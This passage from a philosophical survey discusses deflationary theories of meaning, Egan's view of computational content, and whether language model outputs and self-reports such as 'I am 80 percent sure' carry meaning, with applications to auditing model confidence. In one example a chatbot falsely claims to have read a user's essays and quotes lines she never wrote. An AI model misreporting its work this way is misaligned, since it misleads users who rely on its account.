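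| Interpretationism | Yes, if the best interpretation of Ann includes this belief | To have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it |
| Field's deflationism | Yes, if "It will rain" is a good translation of one of Ann's beliefs | No further relation connects Ann's state with rain |

Fictionalists have applied their view to chatbots. Interpretationism is the view closest to deflationism, and both allow for indeterminacy. But they treat a speaker's own words differently. An interpretationist thinks that even "'dogs' as I use it means dogs" depends on the best interpretation of the speaker. Field, a deflationist, thinks this sentence is close to trivial, because the speaker is translating a word as that same word.

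In "The Status of Content" (1990), Paul Boghossian argued that denying facts about content is incoherent. He took having a truth condition to be the core of having content, and considered two ways to deny that anything has it. One is an error theory, on which every statement ascribing a truth condition is false. The argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose every statement of the form "S has the truth condition that p" is false.
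2. By the schema, such a statement is true if and only if S has that truth condition. So no sentence has a truth condition.
3. Statements ascribing truth conditions are themselves sentences, so they have no truth conditions either.
4. But a sentence without a truth condition can't be false, which contradicts step 1.

The other is non-factualism, the view that statements about content do not state facts. A. J. Ayer held a similar view of ethics, on which "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds only something like a tone of horror to "You stole that money." A non-factualist about content says that "has a truth condition" does not stand for a property. Boghossian argued that this denial needs a robust notion of reference, because every meaningful predicate stands for a property in the thin, deflationary sense. A robust notion of reference brings with it a robust notion of truth, which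 the non-factualist wanted to reject.

Devitt believes in truth-conditional content but thinks both arguments beg the question. He compares them with telling an eliminativist, "You believe that there are no beliefs." She would not describe herself that way, because she plans to replace talk of belief with something else. She might also call content statements disconfirmed rather than false, and then the contradiction in step 4 would not follow. Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad*, also finds Boghossian's argument invalid. Devitt thinks the eliminativist's real problem is that nobody has produced a workable replacement. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, describes a more conservative option, which is to concede that there are no real facts about content but keep talking about it for some purpose other than stating facts.

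Deflationists can resist the argument more simply by rejecting step 1. They accept that "Snow is white" has the truth condition that snow is white, and deny only that it has this condition because of some robust relation. Devitt shows that they can express this denial without contradiction by saying that every statement attributing a *robust* truth condition to a sentence is false, where "false" means only that things are not as stated. It follows that no sentence has a robust truth condition, but sentences can still be true or false in this thin sense.

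Boghossian also argued against deflationism about truth itself. If a deflationist says that "true" does not stand for a property, the claim is false in the thin sense, and in the robust sense it relies on a notion that deflationists reject. This argument works against some ways of stating the view, but Horwich can avoid it because he grants that truth is a property and says only that it is a "logical" one with no underlying nature to discover. The dispute is then about whether anything needs robust truth to explain it, the question raised earlier by cases like Mary's party.

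One might suspect that deflationists are eliminativists who have kept the old vocabulary. Neander raises a similar worry about a related view in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, where she argues that content pragmatism threatens to collapse into eliminativism, dualism or naturalism. Field's version of deflationism has a partial answer. If Ann is planning a picnic and leaves her umbrella at home, "Ann believes that it will rain" is probably a bad translation of her state, and "Ann believes that it will stay dry" a better one. A deflationist can say that the second statement is true and the first false, while an eliminativist rejects both.

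### Translating "I am 80 percent sure"

When a model writes English, readers normally take its words to mean what they would mean by them. On Field's account, this is a translation, which changes only "I" to "the model". By the schema, "I am 80 percent sure" is then true if and only if the model is 80 percent sure. This deflationary truth condition is correct, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what it takes for a model to be 80 percent sure, or how to test whether it is.

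The default translation is still a sensible place to start, because the model uses "80", "percent" and "sure" much as we do in many other sentences. But suppose only 55 percent of the answers it labels "80 percent sure" are right. We could keep the default translation and call the model overconfident, or we could translate its "80 percent sure" as our "55 percent sure" and call its reports accurate. Similarly, someone whose clock is 25 minutes fast can call it wrong or learn to subtract 25 minutes.

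The model's reasoning with its numbers can favour one translation over the other. Suppose it says that it is 80 percent sure Fincher directed a film and 20 percent sure that someone else did. If claims it labels "80 percent" are true 55 percent of the time, and claims it labels "20 percent" are true 10 percent of the time, the second method translates these figures as 55 and 10, which don't add up to 100. The default translation preserves the model's arithmetic but counts its figures as mistaken. The second method makes the figures more accurate on average, but the model then seems to make errors in arithmetic. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer might still sensibly prefer the corrected figures.

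A more serious problem would arise if the model's "sure" followed different conditions from ours. Suppose the model says "I am sure" whenever a topic was common in its training text, and "I am not sure" whenever it was rare. Of 100 answers on common topics, 90 are right and 10 repeat popular misconceptions. Of 100 answers on rare topics, 70 are right. Translating "I am sure" as "This topic is familiar" would then perfectly predict when the model says it. Under the default translation, the model would be wrongly confident about the 10 misconceptions and needlessly doubtful about the 70 correct answers on rare topics.

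Even so, which translation is better depends on what it is for. A researcher predicting what the model will say should use "familiar". A developer trying to teach the model the ordinary use of "sure" has reason to keep the default translation, because it shows where the model misuses the word. A user might prefer "familiar", since it doesn't suggest that the model has assessed its answer, but would also need to know that answers on familiar topics are right nine times out of ten.

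Even without a further fact about what the model means, deflationists can use many facts to guide translation. Field's materials for a theory of meaning include a state's computational role (how it interacts with other states and affects behaviour) and what it reliably indicates. Recordings of activations, and experiments that change them, can therefore help to choose a translation. Field would say that once all these facts are in, the remaining question is which of our words to use. Horwich would ask which regularity explains the rest of the model's use of "sure". If familiarity explained all of it, the word would mean something like "familiar" whatever the auditor's purpose. But a model that also describes people as "sure" in the ordinary way would complicate that answer.

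A realist might reply that training selected the word "sure" to track correct answers, so the word is about correctness and the model often misuses it. A deflationist can accept this history as a reason for the default translation but deny that it makes that translation the only correct one. By Field's standard, the realist needs to show that some fact about the model cannot be explained without a robust relation of reference. Suppose training on geography questions taught a model to state its confidence accurately, and it then did the same in chemistry. We could explain this by saying that the model had learned what "sure" refers to, or equally well by saying that a state which indicates correct answers in both subjects had come to control the word.

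## Egan's deflationary account of computational content, from the 1990s

Field and Horwich asked what gives words their meaning, and the philosopher Frances Egan asks a similar question about states inside a brain or a computer. She has developed her answer since "Computation and Content" (1995), most fully in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Cognitive scientists often say that a pattern of neural activity represents an edge, a face or a place. Egan thinks these patterns are real and cause behaviour, but that saying what they represent adds a helpful description to a theory that could explain the behaviour without it. Researchers describe language models' activations in the same way, for example when they call a direction in activation space "uncertainty", so her account applies fairly directly to their work.

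### The adding machine

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan (2018) uses an adding machine to distinguish vehicles from contents. Suppose the machine stores each number as a voltage. Voltages vary slightly, so we need a rule that groups 0.5 to 1.5 volts as state A, 1.5 to 2.5 volts as state B, and 2.5 to 3.5 volts as state C. Egan calls this rule the realization function, and the states it picks out are the vehicles. Another rule, the interpretation function, maps the vehicles to numbers, which are their contents.

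| Level | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | 1.1 volts | 1.8 volts | 2.9 volts |
| Vehicle, given by the realization function | A | B | C |
| Number, given by the interpretation function | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Write s₁ and s₂ for the input vehicles, s₃ for the vehicle they cause, and f for the interpretation function. The machine adds if, for every pair of inputs within its range,

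$$f(s_3) = f(s_1) + f(s_2)$$

Only the voltages have causal effects, and the numbers describe the pattern in those effects. Egan calls the numbers the machine's mathematical content. On her view, saying that a device computes addition just means treating its inputs as standing for the numbers added and its output as standing for their sum. The vehicles need not look like symbols. A pattern of activation in a neural network can be a vehicle, as long as it plays a causal role in the ability the theory is meant to explain.

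Egan's main scientific example is the vision scientist David Marr's theory of how we detect edges. As she explains in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), Marr proposed that early vision smooths the image on the retina and measures how brightness changes across it. A simplified example, without the smoothing, shows how this finds an edge. Suppose six points in a row have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. For each of the four inner points, we add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own, which gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, where the brightness jumps.

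This arithmetic is not specific to vision. Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the same mechanism would compute the same function in a system for hearing, or in a world where light behaved differently. Similarly, one theory of reaching holds that the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knew the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and some buried treasure could use the same subtraction to plot a course.

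### Theory and gloss

A vision scientist must also explain how the arithmetic helps an animal see. In our surroundings, sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales at once usually have a physical cause, such as the boundary of an object. Egan calls facts like this the ecological component of a theory. What she calls the theory proper has five parts: this component, the mathematical function, the algorithms that compute it, the structures they work on and the processes that operate on those structures. She argues that these parts are enough to explain why the animal usually succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

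None of the five parts mentions representing an edge. Content about edges would be cognitive content, Egan's term for content about the things in the world that matter to the ability in question. She places cognitive content in a gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory. Marr called one of the structures in his theory EDGE. Egan remarks that he could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17", because its role in processing identifies it. The name EDGE only helps readers understand how the structure relates to seeing.

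In her summary of the 2025 book, Egan reduces the view to three claims:

1. To treat a mental or neural state as a representation, we do not have to assume that a special relation connects it with what it represents.
2. A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always attribute content to mental states for some practical purpose, as a way of describing features that are not themselves about anything.

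### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it, and most of these are flies. Realists who explain content by evolutionary function have disagreed about whether the state that triggers the tongue represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan accepts that the state correlates with all three, but denies that any fact about the frog makes one of them the content. She thinks scientists choose between them according to what they want to explain. The last two columns of the table show how each choice would classify two unusual meals.

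| What the scientist wants to explain | What the state represents | Frog snaps at a moving pellet | Frog snaps at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's role in its environment | Fly | Mistake | Accurate |
| How catching prey helps the frog survive | Frog food | Mistake | Mistake |
| How the visual mechanism works | Small dark moving thing | Accurate | Accurate |

The frog's nerves do the same thing in every case. Someone has to choose a reading before they can sort the frog's behavior into accurate and mistaken, and Egan counts this sorting as one of the uses of a gloss. A gloss also connects the theory with the ability that scientists set out to explain, since they started by asking how an animal knows where things are, not how it computes a function. It can pick out one link in a long causal chain, such as the cat in front of someone rather than the cat-shaped pattern on her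 retina, and it helps readers keep track of what a mechanism is doing. Early in a project, it can stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

These purposes limit which readings scientists can choose. Egan's example is someone who interprets the states of a system as the Dow Jones share index. The interpretation is justified only if the states track the market, and barring a miracle, they will do that only if they are causally connected to share prices.

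Nico Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that the frog case shows less than Egan claims. Our inability to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent does not show, in Orlandi's view, that they represent nothing or that the answer depends on our interests. Orlandi adds that how the mechanism works, and in what surroundings, already rules out many answers. Egan can agree with that, because she also requires a causal fit. They disagree about the remaining answers, and a realist who thinks only one is correct still has to say which fact decides between fly and frog food. Neuroscientific practice gives Egan some support. Hacohen and Vishne (2024), in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that researchers routinely treat one neural state as representing several things. A realist could reply that the state really has several contents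 at once.

Egan also imagines a mechanism called Visua, which computes depth and responds to edges on Earth. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows, and this helps the animals there to see. An author writing one textbook for both planets says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. This is accurate on both planets, but readers on Earth need an appendix to find out how anyone sees an edge. The theory proper applies unchanged on both planets, but a gloss is useful only to people who share the interests and surroundings it was written for.

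Egan's view resembles Dennett's, because both let the interpreter choose between equally good readings. But for Dennett a pattern in behaviour is enough, while Egan also requires vehicles that have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. This requirement matters in her dispute with Michael Rescorla, who argues that Bayesian theories of perception need representations because they explain how the visual system estimates the shapes of things in the world. Egan replies that these theories do not yet specify which internal structures do the estimating, and that a theory without vehicles is not committed to representations. By this standard, someone who has read only a language model's transcripts cannot yet say what the model represents internally, however well they can predict its replies.

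### One gate, two functions

If content is only a gloss, the theory proper must work without it. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir doubts that it can, using the example of an electronic gate with two inputs. The gate's output voltage is high when at least one input is high, and low otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high read as 1 | With low read as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
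| Low | Low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Low | High | High | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 0 |
| High | Low | High | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 0 |
| High | High | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If we read high as 1, the output is 1 when either input is 1, so the gate computes OR. If we read low as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the same gate computes AND.

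Shagrir connects the gate to a robot arm with a touch sensor on each side. In one set-up, touching a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the other, touching a sensor produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are touched. It seems natural to explain the arm's movements by OR in the first set-up and by AND in the second. Since the gate is the same in both, Shagrir thinks that something outside it must determine which function it computes. He suggests that the function depends on what the voltages represent, namely pressure on the sensors. If he is right, and Egan is right that such content is a gloss, then a description of what the gate computes is partly a gloss too.

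In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the two set-ups differ in their causes, and that we can describe the causes without saying what represents what. Once we know which voltage a touch produces and how the gate responds to each voltage, we can work out when the arm will move.

This explains well why the arm moves, but it does not quite settle which function the gate computes. We could equally well describe the first arm as staying still only if both sensors are untouched, which makes the gate compute AND. The wiring does not determine whether 1 stands for a touch or for the absence of one. Facchin gives a more extravagant example in *Troubles with mathematical contents*. Suppose a device adds two numbers from 1 to 9, and we replace each number with the American president who held that place in the sequence. When the device adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it also takes Jackson and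 Harrison to Lincoln. According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses such interpretations because they explain nothing, since mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organisation behind an ability. That seems a fair reason to ignore the presidents, but AND and OR are equally ordinary functions, so it gives no clear reason to choose between them.

The gate is a problem for Egan's claim that mathematical content is essential to a computational theory. But she says that mathematical content has a practical rationale, and that there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. She could therefore move mathematical content into the gloss and remain a realist about the voltages and their effects. Someone studying a language model could take the same attitude. Suppose one component makes the model hedge if either of two warning signs is present. We could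 also say that it lets the model commit itself only if both are absent. These descriptions use different logical functions but make the same predictions.

### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies raise a problem for Egan's realism about vehicles. A brain contains an enormous number of signals, and nothing marks some of them as the ones that matter. Mace and Roskies explain that to find a vehicle, experimenters look for activity that correlates with something they have chosen to study, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. Further experiments may change their minds about what the vehicle is. They might decide that the timing of a neuron's signals matters more than the rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies argue that if scientists need content to find the vehicles, placing content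 outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan separates the variable that experimenters study from the content they ascribe. The relation between neural activity and a stimulus feature is usually causal, and she includes it in the theory proper. This relation helps determine the content but is not itself the content. She also accepts that provisionally describing cells in terms of content can guide research. A researcher might guess that certain cells represent edges, find out exactly what they respond to, and then correct the description. But it does not follow that the content was an essential property of the cells.

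Egan gives a similar answer to William Bechtel, who argues that neuroscientists study place cells to discover what those cells represent. Place cells are cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular location. Egan replies that researchers have done the theoretical work once they know what makes a cell fire and how its firing affects the rat's navigation. On her view, saying that the cell "represents this location" is a convenient way of reporting that work.

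This reply deals well with the worry about discovery, since a dream could lead a chemist to the structure of a molecule without becoming part of chemistry. A separate difficulty is what counts as one vehicle. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* notes that rival theories of memory locate the stored trace in molecules, in the connections between neurons, or in groups of neurons, and that it remains unclear which of these represents. A reader commenting on Egan's summary made the related objection that if scientists choose which correlations matter according to what they want to explain, practical interests affect the whole theory and not only the gloss. Egan answered that scientists do begin with an ability they describe in terms of knowledge or representation, but that their explanation of it need not use those terms. This answer leaves open whether two scientists with different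 interests would pick out the same vehicles.

Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's position is unstable and will become either full realism or pragmatism about vehicles as well as content. They cite the philosopher Rosa Cao as an example of the second option. Such a pragmatist can say that a pattern is a representation relative to some method of detecting it, provided that researchers can find the pattern again and that changing it has the effects they would expect from the role they have given it. Whether changing the pattern has those effects is still a fact about the system. The pragmatist gives up only the idea that a system is divided into vehicles before anyone chooses a method.

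The case for this pragmatism is fairly strong for language models. Researchers find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, on examples they have labeled. They may find one direction if they label answers as right or wrong, and a slightly different one if they label them as repeatable or not. Both directions exist as sums of activations, as do countless others nobody has looked for. Egan can say that the real vehicles are the ones that play a causal role in the ability under study. But if both directions play some role, researchers cannot use her realism to determine whether they have found two vehicles or two measurements of one.

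### Adversarial images and face cells

Other critics argue that some explanations fail without cognitive content. Facchin's example is the adversarial image. Engineers alter a picture that a neural network classifies correctly, so slightly that people see no difference, and the network then confidently mislabels it. These mistakes came as a surprise, even though we know exactly which function such a network computes, because people built it. Other networks also tend to make the same mistake on the same altered image, although their internal numbers are quite different. Facchin concludes that mathematical contents cannot explain the shared errors, because those contents vary from network to network while the errors stay the same.

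He then describes two proposed explanations and argues that both rely on cognitive content. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that networks use image features that help to predict the right label but that a tiny alteration can disrupt. Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to an altered image. They suggested that networks fail to distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. For example, a toy tiger looks like a tiger but doesn't appear to be a real one.

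Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is less of a problem for Egan than Facchin thinks. Certain patterns of pixels go along with certain labels in the images people use to train and test the networks, and Egan could include this fact in the ecological component. Networks that learn from similar images could then share their mistakes despite having different internal numbers. Facchin doubts this because the mistakes carry over even between networks trained on different sets of images, but those sets may well contain the same patterns. Zhou and Firestone's explanation is harder for Egan to accommodate because it seems to depend on how a network represents the toy.

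Egan also addresses why these cases count as mistakes. Given an altered image, the network still correctly computes the same function. Its answer is wrong only because we wanted the name of the thing in the picture. Similarly, Egan says that a visual system that mistakes a shadow for an edge in poor light is computing its usual function in conditions where doing so is not enough for seeing.

In a 2025 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Heemskerk argues against the account while accepting its conditions. He agrees that content belongs in the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell states apart and something other than their convenience determines it. But he argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in monkeys meets both conditions.

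Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They found that a cell's response was close to a dot product, which is the sum of the 50 numbers after each is multiplied by the cell's sensitivity to it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a face has just a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 5. A cell with sensitivities of 1 to shape and 0 to appearance gives (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = 3, while a cell with the reverse sensitivities gives 5. Both cells compute the same function, so Heemskerk argues that the scientists must be telling them apart by their content. The cells also differ in their sensitivities, which are numbers too, but he argues that these numbers would be arbitrary if we did not know which aspects of a face they measure.

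Heemskerk limits content to what the system can detect and what later parts of the system can use, to show that content does not depend on the scientist's convenience. Imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, connected to neurons that respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter with an electrode could tell the two colours apart, but the animal could not, because the neuron gives the rest of the brain no information about which colour is present. Heemskerk concedes to Egan that any talk of the cells Chang and Tsao studied as representing faces is a gloss, because they gave "shape" a precise technical definition but left "face" undefined.

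Egan could accept nearly all of this and still deny that she needs content. She would put what the cells respond to in her ecological component, and what later areas can use in her account of the processes. Heemskerk objects that the ecological component includes far too much because, for example, faces reliably appear with hands. But once her account of the processes is added, the theory proper can rule out the hands as well as he can, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the other facts "content".

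If a frog cannot distinguish a fly from a pellet, his rule suggests that its state represents small dark moving things. This is a principled way to choose between the three readings, which most realists have not offered. But it implies that a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake, and the ability to make mistakes was one of the main reasons for talking about content.

### A direction called "uncertainty"

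Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations and take the dot product of the activations with it, just as for a face cell. The result is usually high when the model is about to give a wrong answer. When they steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, its stated confidence falls. They name the direction "uncertainty". Egan's distinction would divide their findings like this:

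| Part of the account | What it would include here |
|---|---|
| Mathematical function | The dot product of the activations with the direction |
| Algorithm | The steps by which earlier layers produce this value from the text |
| Structures | The activations at particular layers and positions in the text |
| Processes | The ways in which later layers use the value, for example to lower a stated percentage |
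| Ecological component | The fact that, on questions like those tested, high values usually precede wrong answers |
| Gloss | "The model represents its own uncertainty" |

Researchers may also disagree about the upper rows, since more than one circuit can account for what a network does. But those disagreements are about how the network works, and further experiments can provide evidence about them. If two researchers agreed on the first five rows and one preferred the name "unfamiliarity", Egan would say they differed only about which description was more useful.

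The name still determines which readings count as errors, just as the choice between "sure" and "familiar" did in translating a model's words. So an auditor who is told only that the "uncertainty detector" has a 10 percent error rate also needs to know what the researchers counted as an error.

The ecological component is also the part most likely to fail when people use the model for something new. Suppose that the value is high before wrong answers on trivia questions, but on legal questions it is high whenever the wording is old-fashioned. The network computes the same function in both settings, as Visua does on Earth and Twin Earth, but "uncertainty" is a reasonable gloss for trivia and a misleading one for law. A term that covered both would be accurate, but like "edgedow" it wouldn't help someone decide whether to trust an answer. A developer who relies on the name should therefore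 check the correlation again in each new setting.

Heemskerk's distinction between what an experimenter can read and what a system can use also matters here. A probe might predict a model's errors very well from information that no later layer uses. Egan's vehicles have to play a causal role in the ability that the theory explains, so this information would not be a vehicle for anything the model does about its errors. Calling it the model's uncertainty would be a mistake about the network that no choice of gloss could fix. The steering experiment guards against this mistake, but it shows only that the direction can affect stated confidence when researchers manipulate it, not that it normally does.

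### Is the model's own sentence a gloss?

Suppose that a high value on this direction leads the model to output "I am unsure". This sentence can look like another gloss, because it seems to describe the same state as the researchers' gloss in much the same words.

Egan's treatment of everyday talk about the mind gives this some support. Orlandi reports that Egan compares ascribing a belief with measuring a temperature. When we say that a room is at 20 degrees Celsius, we use a number to pick out a physical property, and do not suppose that the room contains a number. Similarly, when we say that Ann believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out causes in her that help us predict what she will do. Ann's own statement "I believe it is raining" could pick out the same causes. Orlandi adds that the description has to pick out the causes of rain-related behaviour and not, say, of uncontrollable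 laughter. A model's report "I am unsure" could likewise be a poor gloss, if it came from a state that had nothing to do with whether the model checks its answer or changes its mind.

Two reasons count against treating the model's sentence exactly like the researchers' label. First, writing "I am unsure" can change the model's later answers, while renaming the direction would not change the model's behavior, so the sentence is a vehicle as well as a possible description of one. Second, people add a gloss to a theory for some purpose, but a model that writes "I am unsure" may have neither a theory of its own activations nor a purpose in describing them. It may be better to say that users treat the sentence as a gloss when they rely on it to predict what the model will do.

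Egan's account of inner states takes the meaning of public language for granted. She says that utterances and marks on a page get their meaning from conventions about how people use them, and her account of the frog relies on such conventions. Quine's puzzle about rabbits arises for flies too, since whatever detects a fly also detects a brief time slice of a fly. Egan says that we choose "fly" because scientists write their theories in public language, which has a word for flies but no ordinary word for their time slices. This works only if the word "fly" already means something. If its meaning depended on another gloss, that gloss would need meaningful words of its own, and the explanation would never end. Someone who also wants to be a deflationist about public language therefore needs a view like Field's or Horwich's.

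This allows "I am unsure" to have a fairly definite meaning in English even if no state of the network has a definite content. But English speakers use "unsure" mainly about people, and their conventions do not determine which feature of a network would make the sentence true. If an auditor finds that the sentence does not match the direction, the model may have misreported its state, or the researchers may have named the direction for a purpose of their own, such as predicting errors, that does not fit the ordinary meaning of "unsure". The auditor can make the second explanation less likely by deciding before the test what users will do with the report and choosing the description of the direction to match.

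Even if the theory proper explains everything the model does, words like "unsure" may still have a serious use. Chirimuuta gives a reason to think so in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. If scientific explanations by their nature include only causes, meaning will be absent from them, and its absence does not count against our ordinary practice of asking what someone meant and whether it was true. Her argument concerns people, who clearly give and ask for reasons. Applying it to a language model requires some grounds for thinking that the model takes part in that practice, and does not merely produce sentences that people can use in it.

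## Interpreting language models as speakers and believers, from 2020

Egan could assume that "I am unsure" already has a meaning in English, because people have conventions for using it. Since about 2020, philosophers and linguists have disagreed about whether such a sentence keeps its meaning when a language model produces it, and whether the model believes anything. These are separate questions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine someone with ordinary beliefs and desires who knows no French but recites French sentences by sound. She has a mind, but we can still ask whether the sentences mean anything when she recites them.

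### What the sentence means and what the speaker means

The public meaning of a sentence can differ from what its producer means by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example of a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9, where he thinks Mary is, and says that she should have it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped at 4 pm, though it is now 5 pm. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at 7 pm has followed the doctor's words, although he meant something else.

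Similarly, a model's self-report might have a public meaning even if the model meant nothing by it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing some to show an agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call this reply false only if it has its ordinary meaning. Someone who thinks the words are meaningless can still complain that they were likely to mislead Guinzburg, but an auditor who wants to count false self-reports has to assume that they can be false.

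### The case that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that a sentence has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the baseball bat. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker with one of them. In Sita's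 case, it is enough that a thought about a flying animal explains why she used the word, even if she made no conscious decision.

They argue that language models lack even these implicit intentions. A network's tokens often do not match words or other units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same numerical code in a text about caves as in one about baseball. The network learns which tokens tend to follow which others. So if a chatbot mentions bats when someone asks about flying mammals, there is no fact about which kind of bat it mentioned. Readers give the answer an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they sensibly choose the reading most likely to teach them something.

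If this is right, "I am 80 percent sure" is neither true nor false when a model outputs it. An auditor could look for the most useful meaning to pretend the sentence has, but could not find out whether it was literally accurate.

The argument from numerical codes is weaker than it looks, because the code is only the first step in processing. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that later layers draw on the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" can differ between text about the cave and text about the baseball game. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly reply that a difference between two lists of numbers does not make one of them about animals. But we can ask a similar question about what makes one of two patterns of activity in Sita's brain about animals.

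Stone and Stojnić reject the other premise, that meaningful words require intentions. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake. She has still used the word "bat", so her intention did not determine which word she used. On their account, which word she used depends on which stored item her speech system selected and on that item's history. For example, "racket" in the sporting sense came through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. They argue that a chatbot can also produce words with the right histories without having a mind.

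The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from two older theories of linguistic meaning. Gareth Evans held that many people who use a name have never met its bearer and depend on others who have. Ruth Millikan held that a word has its function because earlier uses helped speakers and hearers, so people kept copying it. Grindrod argues that a model can produce meaningful words by drawing on a language people have already established, even if its internal states fail the tests for having thoughts.

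Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to arguments of this kind that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The example shows that a new intention can change what a name refers to, but not that keeping the reference requires an intention. A model that outputs "Napoleon died on Saint Helena" has not given the name to something new. The case for public meaning therefore seems stronger, although its defenders disagree about how to make it. Steffen Koch, for example, relies on the causal theory of reference, a strategy that Green calls needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*.

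### Libraries and invented names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues compare language models with libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their outputs derives from human texts. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because it is causally linked to a page that someone wrote, even if the copier was switched on by accident.

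Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human texts. Each word might keep its meaning, but if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like letters made by wind in sand. Another program replaces one name in a human sentence with another. It might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that language models preserve the intelligibility of their training text. A model trained on gibberish would output gibberish, but if the training text is intelligible, someone could understand the output by following the conventions of the language.

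Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. If speakers of English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, wrote the same strings of letters as English speakers, a model would learn the same weights from them and give the same outputs. But a photocopier would also print identical pages from an English book and an English* book with the same text, and each copy would mean what its original meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, so it is unclear why the same insensitivity to meaning should count against a model.

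Self-reports are harder for the library view to explain. In a photocopied diary, "I" refers to the diarist. When a model outputs "I am sure", the word "sure" can inherit its meaning from human texts, but "I" cannot inherit a referent, because it referred to different people in different texts. It can inherit the rule that "I" refers to the speaker, but the library view does not treat the model as a speaker, so the rule gives "I" no referent.

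Lederman and Mahowald find a further difficulty in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 invented it, no human text had used it for him, so the name's reference cannot be copied from human text.

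Perhaps someone's intentions supply the reference instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a problem with each.

| Whose intentions? | Problem |
|---|---|
| The people who rated replies during training | Models without this training could probably invent names too |
| The developers | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
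| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet days, its croak would count as an English word |

Interpretationism offers a simpler answer. If beliefs, desires and intentions explain the model's behaviour well, it has them, and it can introduce a name as people do. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers and how easy it is to use. They treat the invented names as some evidence that models have attitudes. But they also have some sympathy for keeping the library view and denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

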